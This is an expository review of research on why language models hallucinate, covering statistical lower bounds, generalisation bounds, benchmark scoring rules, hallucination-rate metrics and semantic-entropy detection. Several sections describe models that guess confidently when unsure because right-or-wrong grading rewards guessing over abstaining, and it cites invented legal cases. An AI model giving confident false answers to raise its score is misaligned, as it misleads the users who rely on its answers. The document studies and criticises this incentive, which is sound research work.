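The rule can also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected ones make up 20% of training text. Valid texts are half of the test, so these rejections add 10 points to the misclassification rate. If the model is calibrated, it also gives about 20% of its own probability to texts below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of the model's probability can go to valid texts below the threshold, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. With 364 errors for every valid text, that is 0.3%, so the other 19.7% of the model's output must be errors.

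Adding the two cases gives the theorem:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single point. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to accepted texts and the share of training text they make up.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If accepted texts make up 80% of training text but the model gives them a total probability of only 70%, δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probability of every accepted text by 1.71, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, raises that total to 80% and lowers the training loss, the average of −ln p̂(x), by about 0.026. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the absolute slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier, measured where the multiplier is 1. If the slope is not zero, a small adjustment would reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has a δ of about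 zero. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

A small δ is a weak requirement, because even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it. But a model that always abstains has a large δ, which is 0.95 if abstentions make up 5% of the training text. This δ cancels the rest of the bound, as it should, because the model never errs.

### The bound for birthdays

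For arbitrary facts, the misclassification rate must be high, and Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound that uses the singleton rate. Each prompt asks about one person. Nature draws that person's correct answer at random, independently of everyone else's, and each training example either gives the answer or abstains. With N training examples, every training method satisfies the following with probability at least 99%:

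error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to one prompt (the smallest such number if prompts differ). For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is about 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 0.2, the bound depends heavily on N.

| Training examples | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none, since the result is negative |
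| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.189 − δ |

The bound is positive only once N reaches about 330,000. At a billion examples it is nearly exact, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about 0.200 in this case.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, covering 200 people once each and 80 people ten times each. Although 71% of the 280 people appear only once, the singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 0.2. The error rate likewise applies when questions arrive in the same proportions as the training examples, so users who ask mostly about obscure people will see more errors.

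The newer theorem matters most when the number of wrong answers is moderate. In Kalai and Vempala's bound, the third term at 99% confidence is 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound is negative at a singleton rate of 0.2, however large the corpus is. Their bound works for lunches, where the many possible combinations of people, foods, places and dates produce far more false statements for each true one.

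### Replacing calibration

Miscalibration is hard to measure for whole statements because it depends on the true distribution of text. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) replace it with the innovation rate, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. The model's trainer can estimate this rate. If the training data are all true, a model cannot err without innovating. They also prove that the reverse nearly holds.

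Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most K/|U|. With probability at least 1 − a,

error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(a|U|))

With a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, errors make up at least 99.99% of the innovation rate, at 99% confidence. This bound also holds for uncalibrated models, so a model can avoid it only by producing no new statements.

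Das and Srivastava's bound also does not depend on the size of the corpus. Kalai and Vempala had one version of their theorem with fewer assumptions, but its error term grew with the corpus. In the example above, that version gives no information after about a million documents, which might suggest that more data could eliminate errors. Das and Srivastava's bound avoids this problem, but it becomes much weaker when they translate it back into missing mass, because they have to divide by K + 1. A missing mass of 20% then guarantees an error rate of only about two in ten million, even for a perfectly calibrated model, so the useful bound is the one stated in terms of innovation.

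They tested the idea on models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. One human and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. For every judge, the share of texts rejected closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about hallucination, because a text can fail that test by being gibberish and because modern models write many new sentences that are true.

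### Experiments with controlled facts

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the original theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for publication. Its simplest models learned film facts written as six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model learned which item tends to follow which, so it could start with a real actor and go on to name a film that actor was not in.

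As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model's hallucination rate would have had to reach nearly 100%. The lower figure is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns tested only the direction of each effect, and did not check the inequality numerically, because the strength of each effect varied a lot between kinds of model.

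Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by training four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and repeating some of the examples. For T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% and increased miscalibration. Accuracy on prompted questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. They suggest that the repetition moved probability towards facts the model had learned well and away from uncertain ones.

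In the two GPT-2 models, repetition early in training cut hallucination by 8–10%, but repetition late in training increased it. The increase does not contradict the theorem, because miscalibration allows a lower error rate but does not guarantee one. A model can also be miscalibrated by giving too much probability to falsehoods.

### Where the lower bounds stop applying

The classification test draws its errors uniformly from E, so its result depends on which errors we choose to include. Take a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. With the 364 wrong dates in E, the rule rejects the correct date, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The true rate is 99.7%. Now add 10,000 impossible dates such as "32 January" to E, and suppose the model gives them no probability. The threshold falls to 1/10,364, the rule accepts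 all 365 real dates, and the bound drops to about 3.5%, which is still correct but almost useless. The theorem gives a strong bound only if E contains errors that are hard to tell from valid answers.

The assumption that facts have no pattern is reasonable for birthdays but less so for what people eat for lunch, since some people eat the same thing every day. Kalai and Vempala's bound allows some statements to be more likely than others, but it weakens as these differences in likelihood grow. It does not apply to facts that follow rules. For example, a model that has learned how numbers work can correctly state that 17 is less than 124,398, even if nobody has ever written that down.

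The proofs also concern base models. The inequalities still hold for a chatbot after further training, but δ may then be so large that the bound allows an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues expect a model that does not hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in this sense. GPT-4's calibration error rose after reinforcement learning, which fits that expectation, although that error was measured on multiple-choice tests and is not the same as δ. A chatbot that searches the web can also find facts that were not in its training data.

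Invented references show that a low singleton rate does not guarantee a low error rate. Publications tend to appear many times in training data because authors' home pages, indexes and other papers' reference lists mention them. The singleton rate should therefore be low, and the lower bound on the error rate close to zero. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references, and in 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up.

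Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be a source of error. A database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable than a neural network, which has to store the titles in parameters that also encode everything else. Their general theorem covers such failures, because a model that represents something badly also misclassifies it. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must err at least half the time, however often both sentences appear in its training data.

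### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use the theory of computation to prove that no language model can learn all computable functions. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the true answer to every question, and conclude that every model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate.

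Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, showing that there is a single set of true answers for which every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. The proof uses a diagonal argument. Every model is a computer program, so all possible models can be put in a numbered list, and so can all possible questions. The true answer to question k is then chosen to differ from the answers of the first k models. The tenth model is therefore wrong on question 10 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onward. Better data or a different architecture cannot prevent this, because the list already includes every model they could produce.

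One objection to the diagonal argument is that a model may abstain. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a system, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, that never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" whenever it can't answer. The diagonal argument holds against this counterexample only if an abstention counts as a wrong answer. That is a reasonable definition of failure for a problem solver, but most people would not call an abstention a hallucination.

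Suzuki and colleagues reply that infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. A model that errs on every question after the twentieth errs on infinitely many questions, but users ask one of them only about once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any set of true answers and any distribution of questions, some training method makes the error probability as small as desired, given enough correct training examples.

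Their proof uses a program that memorises every training example and returns an empty reply to any question it has not seen. Its error rate is at most the missing mass, which shrinks as the data grow. But to cover questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They also show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language. Their theorem therefore shows that infinitely many errors need not be a practical problem, but it gives no reason to expect low error rates from any model that people can train. For a finite corpus, the missing mass is the more informative quantity.

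### Upper bounds from compression

An upper bound is usually a generalisation bound, in which the loss on new data is at most the loss on the training data plus a penalty. For a model chosen without using the data, the penalty at confidence 1 − a is √(ln(1/a)/(2m)) for m independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1. Training chooses a model because it fits the data, so the bound for a trained model has to allow for all the other models that training might have chosen.

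Classical bounds limit a model's error rate on new data by measuring how many different patterns a whole family of models can fit. For large networks these bounds are vacuous, meaning that they permit an error rate no better than guessing, or even above 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this largely to the very large number of parameters. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed the difficulty in a 2017 paper by training standard image classifiers on randomly labelled images, whose labels the networks learned almost perfectly. A bound that covers every network in the family must also cover these networks, which can only guess on new images.

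PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by treating models unequally. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The allowed failure probability a is then shared out in proportion to these weights. In a simple version for a single chosen model, the result is

loss on new data ≤ training loss + Δ × √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/a))/2m)

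where Δ is the range of the loss. If the weights favour models with short descriptions, then ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the model's compressed size in bits. A model that fits a lot of data and compresses well must have found real patterns, because few short descriptions exist and one is unlikely to fit by luck.

The size of these models explains why success took so long. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to describe. With a million examples, the penalty is 197, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. A penalty of 0.1 would require a description that fits in about 3.6 kilobytes.

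According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network in 2017 by searching for the distribution over parameters that gave the best bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compression to obtain bounds for networks trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, but described them as "far from tight". According to that paper, a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have a sharp bound if it compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. At 30 kilobytes, the formula above gives an upper limit of about 37% on the error rate.

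*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the method to language models by treating each document as one example. The method worked only for versions of GPT-2 compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated each token as an example instead, using a theorem that does not require the tokens to be independent. The training set they used for the LLaMA family has 1.2 trillion tokens, which allows a much longer description of the model.

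As a rough calculation, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bits per parameter takes 140 billion bits. Loss is measured in bits of surprise per token, and spreading 10% of the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens limits its range to about 18 bits. The penalty is then about 3.6 bits per token. Random guessing has a loss of 15 bits per token, so a model with a low training loss gets a non-vacuous bound. Lotfi and colleagues obtained such bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B.

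A non-vacuous bound can still be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by roughly 10,000 internal features instead of a billion parameters. For GPT-2 Small, its bound on the loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. The measured loss is equivalent to choosing among about 165 equally likely tokens, but the bound only guarantees that this number is below about 29,000.

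### Why a bound on loss does not limit falsehoods

Even a tight bound on how well a model predicts tokens would leave its error rate almost unconstrained. Suppose every text has 100 tokens, one of which is an obscure person's birthday. A model predicts the other 99 tokens as well as possible but spreads its probability for the birthday evenly over 365 dates. Its loss exceeds a perfect predictor's by log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, per text. This is only 0.085 bits per token, yet 99.7% of the texts the model generates contain a false date.

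A limit in the other direction does exist. Suppose real text contains no errors and the model puts a share e of its probability on texts that do. Real texts then receive only 1 − e of the model's probability in total, so its average loss per text must exceed the best possible loss by at least log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits. Turning this around, if the excess loss is D bits per text,

error rate ≤ 1 − 2^(−D)

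For the birthday model, D is 8.5 bits and the upper limit on the error rate is 99.7%, which equals the model's actual error rate. To guarantee an error rate below 5%, D must be under 0.074 bits for a whole text, or 0.0007 bits per token. Existing bounds are loose by whole bits per token. They also limit the total loss, whereas D is the excess over the best possible loss, which nobody knows for real language. Real training text also contains falsehoods, and predicting them accurately lowers the loss.

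Lotfi and colleagues' bound is also restricted to new draws of the next token after contexts that occurred in the training data, so it gives no guarantee for prompts outside that data. Their experiments suggest that arbitrary facts are a hard case for this approach. As they compressed a model further, its recall of memorised facts deteriorated faster than its recognition of structured patterns. An arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, follows no rule that would shorten its description, so a model compressed enough to give a tight bound may have lost it.

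A bound on the error rate itself needs a loss that counts wrong answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove such a bound for models given extra training on tasks with checkable answers. They treat the pretrained model as given, so only the change from the extra training has to be described. They first train a model without tight limits on its size, then train a second copy to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, sometimes only one. The bound depends on the final model, not on how it was found, so the large first model adds nothing to the bound's penalty for description length.

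To deal with the randomness of sampled answers, Zhu and colleagues separate the random draws from the model, which makes each answer a fixed function of the question, the draws and the model's parameters. With m training questions, k sampled answers to each and a change that takes C bits to describe, the penalty at confidence 1 − a is

(1 + 1/√k) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/a))/2m)

If the change takes 100 bits and the model gives 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions, the penalty at 95% confidence is 8 percentage points. A model that is right 80% of the time on its training questions is then right at least 72% of the time on new questions from the same source. On mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, Zhu and colleagues' guaranteed accuracies were within 6–11% of the measured ones. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the original models' performance.

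The guarantee requires that the pretrained model was fixed before anyone drew the training questions. If those questions were already in its pretraining data, the proof does not apply. The guarantee also covers only questions from the same source as the training questions, with answers that a program can check.

A fresh test set gives a tighter limit on the error rate with less effort. Zhu and colleagues note that the penalty for description length disappears when the model is chosen independently of the questions used to evaluate it. With 10,000 new questions, the simple formula for a model fixed in advance gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many parameters the model has.

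## How scoring rules reward or discourage guessing

A chatbot can avoid false answers by abstaining, so the theorems about base models don't rule out removing hallucinations in later training. But on most benchmarks, a model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure scores lower than one that guesses, which gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

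p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining always earns 0, so any answer with a probability p above zero of being correct has a higher expected score. Such an answer exists whenever there are finitely many candidates and at least one is right. The probabilities of the m candidates then add up to at least 1, so the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1/m. Abstaining is therefore never optimal, as Kalai and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays would average about 2.7 points and 997 errors, and so score higher than a model that always abstains. Web search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

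Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2025 with figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

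### Penalties for wrong answers

Now let a wrong answer cost L points. The expected score of answering becomes p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). If we call this threshold t and solve for L, we get

L = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
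| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%.

A grader can also give 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), so this scheme favours the same choices as one that gives 0 for abstaining and deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

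Penalties of this kind are old. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970, and several Indian entrance exams use or have used such penalties. The American SAT once deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. That sets the threshold for answering at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right, so students gained nothing on average from guessing blindly but still gained from answering on a weak hunch.

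When wrong answers carry a large penalty, answering is worthwhile only at very high confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on school mathematics, medical and science questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, the confidence threshold is 99%. A model that answered every question and got 98% right would average 0.98 − 2 = −1.02 points per question, which is worse than never answering.

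Testing at a single threshold t shows only whether the model's confidence is above t. Suppose graders draw t uniformly from 0 to 1 and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and t for abstaining. If the model answers whenever its confidence q exceeds t, its score averaged over t is [1 + a − (q − a)²]/2, where a is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Testing at many thresholds therefore creates the same incentive to be calibrated as the proper scoring reward that Damani and colleagues used in training.

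### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025, to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The programming benchmark SWE-bench, for instance, scores an abstention the same as a failed bug fix.

The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

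Graders that accept some wrong answers encourage guessing even more. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers lowers that threshold to about 44%.

The ten benchmarks were chosen for their influence, not sampled at random. HELM, the framework behind one of the leaderboards, also includes a bias test on which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now runs a version of the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam that lets models decline to answer.

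### Hiding and stating the scoring

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, an approach they call an open rubric. A prompt might say that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

In February 2026, researchers tested whether stating how answers are scored would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The researchers ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the method. The table gives the average score per question.

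| Model | Method | Hidden, penalty 0 | Stated, penalty 0 | Hidden, penalty 1 | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Unaided | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two answers | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | Unaided | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Two answers | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | Unaided | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Two answers | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
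| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unaided | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two answers | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With a penalty of 0, the score is accuracy. When the scoring was hidden, the method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring was stated, the method raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73, but it also worked differently because the prompt now included an instruction always to guess. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. The small gain therefore came from choosing between answers and does not measure the value of abstaining.

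Penalising wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile, even if the penalty is mild and hidden. Gemini's two hidden scores imply that it got about 28% of questions wrong unaided and 9% with the method. Per 100 questions, the method gave up 10 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones, so it raises the score at any penalty above 10/19, or about 0.53. For the other three models, the threshold was between about 0.2 and 0.4.

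Every unaided model scored higher when the researchers stated the penalty of 1 than when they hid it, and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

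Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since then, so these scores describe the models of early 2026.

### Error rate against answer rate

The error rate of a model that can abstain depends on how readily it answers. To show this, researchers rank the model's answers from most to least confident, keep only the top fraction, and plot the error rate among the kept answers as that fraction varies. The plot is usually called a risk–coverage curve. The general approach is called selective prediction, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses it to compare ways of training models to abstain.

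Take ten answers in order of falling confidence, of which the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong.

| Answers given | Wrong | Error rate among answers given | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 2 | −6 |

The best place to stop depends on the penalty. At a penalty of 3 the model should give only three answers, while at a penalty of 1 it could give six or eight. With no penalty, it loses nothing by giving all ten.

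The area under the curve summarises it in one number. For a finite test, this is the average of the error rates after one answer, two answers, and so on up to ten, which is 0.189 here. A random order would give 0.40 on average, which is the overall error rate. A perfect order, with all four wrong answers last, would give 0.113.

Smaller areas are better, but the area depends on both accuracy and the quality of the ranking. A model that errs on 10% of questions and ranks its answers at random has an expected area of 0.10, which is lower than the area for either order above. Subtracting the area for a perfect order isolates the quality of the ranking, and in the example leaves 0.076. Grading mistakes also distort the curve. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a valid answer may be missing from the list of accepted answers. If the model was confident in that answer,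 the curve shows a false error near its start, where few other answers dilute it.

Two models with a similar trade-off between how many questions they answer and how often those answers are wrong can look very different if one abstains more. In their own SimpleQA run, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of questions and got 57% of those answers wrong, while the older o4-mini answered 97.4% and got 79% wrong. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 98.5% and got 78% of those answers wrong, almost the same as o4-mini, so most of the apparent difference in reliability came from GPT-5-mini abstaining more often. Guessing also raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy over all questions from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

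A developer can use the curve to pick a confidence cutoff that meets a target error rate. Guaranteeing that rate for new questions requires further steps, such as those of conformal prediction.

### What a hallucination rate divides by

The most widely quoted hallucination rates come from AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, and models answer them once, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

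wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate's denominator leaves out questions the model got right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It can be high even if the model is rarely wrong.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led the benchmark, answering 57% of questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, quotes its hallucination rate as 86%. The model was therefore wrong on 86% of the remaining 43%, or 37% of all questions. If it gave no partial answers, it was wrong on 39% of the questions it attempted, so the same results produce three different error rates.

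| Denominator | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it did not get right | 37/43 | 86% |
| Questions it answered | 37/94 | 39% |
| All questions | 37/100 | 37% |

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These rates are shares of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, so converting them into shares of all questions requires the models' accuracies. A rate of 59% would mean wrong answers to 15% of all questions at 75% accuracy, and to 24% at 60% accuracy. The gap between the two models may also be due to chance. If each model failed to answer 1,000 questions correctly, the difference of 4 points would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

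Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Fable 5.2 is therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it got wrong, is about 12/21, or 57%.

A low rate is not evidence of knowledge, because a model that always abstains would score 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, with only about 1.7 billion parameters, is third lowest at 8%. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, led an earlier version of the page with 1%.

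The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5 of every 9 questions on which it now abstains or answers partially. It would be right on 84% of questions and still wrong on 12%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 12/16, or 75%. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its main index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The model would gain 0.5 points for accuracy and lose about 0.9 for hallucination, so its index score would fall.

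The net score avoids this problem, but its penalty suits only some uses. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right with a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. These figures imply that the newer model gained 1.8 points of right answers and 1.8 points of wrong ones, so both have a net score of about 43. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Fable 5 would score about −0.6 and Fable 5.1 about −4.2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports the same tendency in Claude Opus 5, which improved by 7 points on the benchmark while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, because it answered more often when unsure.

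### Whether benchmarks sustain hallucination

The incentive proof shows which behaviour scores higher, but not that this leads developers to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, algorithms and models by their benchmark scores, and Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same argument when it launched AA-Omniscience. But accuracy scores do not always decide what a company releases. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining gave it a lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini.

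Training experiments provide more direct evidence that incentives change behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for abstaining to reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that rewarding guesses can sustain hallucination, but the experiment changed the training reward directly, whereas a public leaderboard influences a model only through its developers' decisions.

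The incentive to guess may come more from human raters than from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about guessing but adds that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their preferences then rewards the language model for sounding certain. If this effect is strong, changing how benchmarks score abstention would leave much of the problem in place.

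Critics have also questioned how much the theory explains. In a commentary on OpenAI's announcement, Russ Abbott objects that OpenAI confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements, and bases its claim to have found the source of hallucinations on that confusion. His point counts against treating benchmark scores as the origin of false answers, since base models produce false answers before anyone scores them. But Kalai and colleagues attribute the origin to pretraining and only the persistence to scoring, so the objection doesn't refute their argument about incentives. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the idea is not new. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work on penalties, and present two proposals as new: stating the penalty in the prompt, and changing the main benchmarks instead of adding separate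 hallucination tests.

The main caveat from Kalai and colleagues is that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose will not add that a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model has to judge the stakes. A model could adjust correctly to every stated penalty and still guess at the dose. Tests with hidden scoring are closer to ordinary use in this respect. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such tests could measure how well a model judges the severity of an error, if graders could agree on how much harm each error does.

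## Detecting errors by comparing repeated answers

To abstain at the right times, a system needs a way to identify doubtful answers. One way is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers disagree. This requires no answer key and, in its simplest form, no access to the model's internals.

### Entropy over meanings

Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is

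H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and ln k when k outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the meanings of a model's answers. Farquhar and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A second language model judges this.
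3. Estimate the probability of each group and compute H.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Discrete semantic entropy, the version of the method that uses only counts, takes 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 as the probabilities, so H = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 1.17 nats. That is about the same spread as 3.2 equally likely meanings.

Entropy over wordings treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. If all ten answers are worded differently, this entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if they all paraphrase one correct answer. Semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings, would be zero in that case.

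The other version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and divides by the total for all the samples. Suppose a model is asked four times for the capital of Australia. Two answers are Canberra, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, one is Sydney (0.4) and one is Melbourne (0.2). The total is 2.0, so the groups have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and H is 0.80 nats. With counts alone, the probabilities would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and H would be 1.04 nats.

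The total can exceed 1 because these are average probabilities per token (geometric means), not probabilities of whole texts. Averaging stops long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging has little theoretical justification, but the two versions of semantic entropy detected errors about equally well.

### The 2024 experiments

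Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school mathematics. Some collections supply a passage containing the answer, but they withheld these passages because the models made too few errors with them. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong against the answer key.

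| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.687 |

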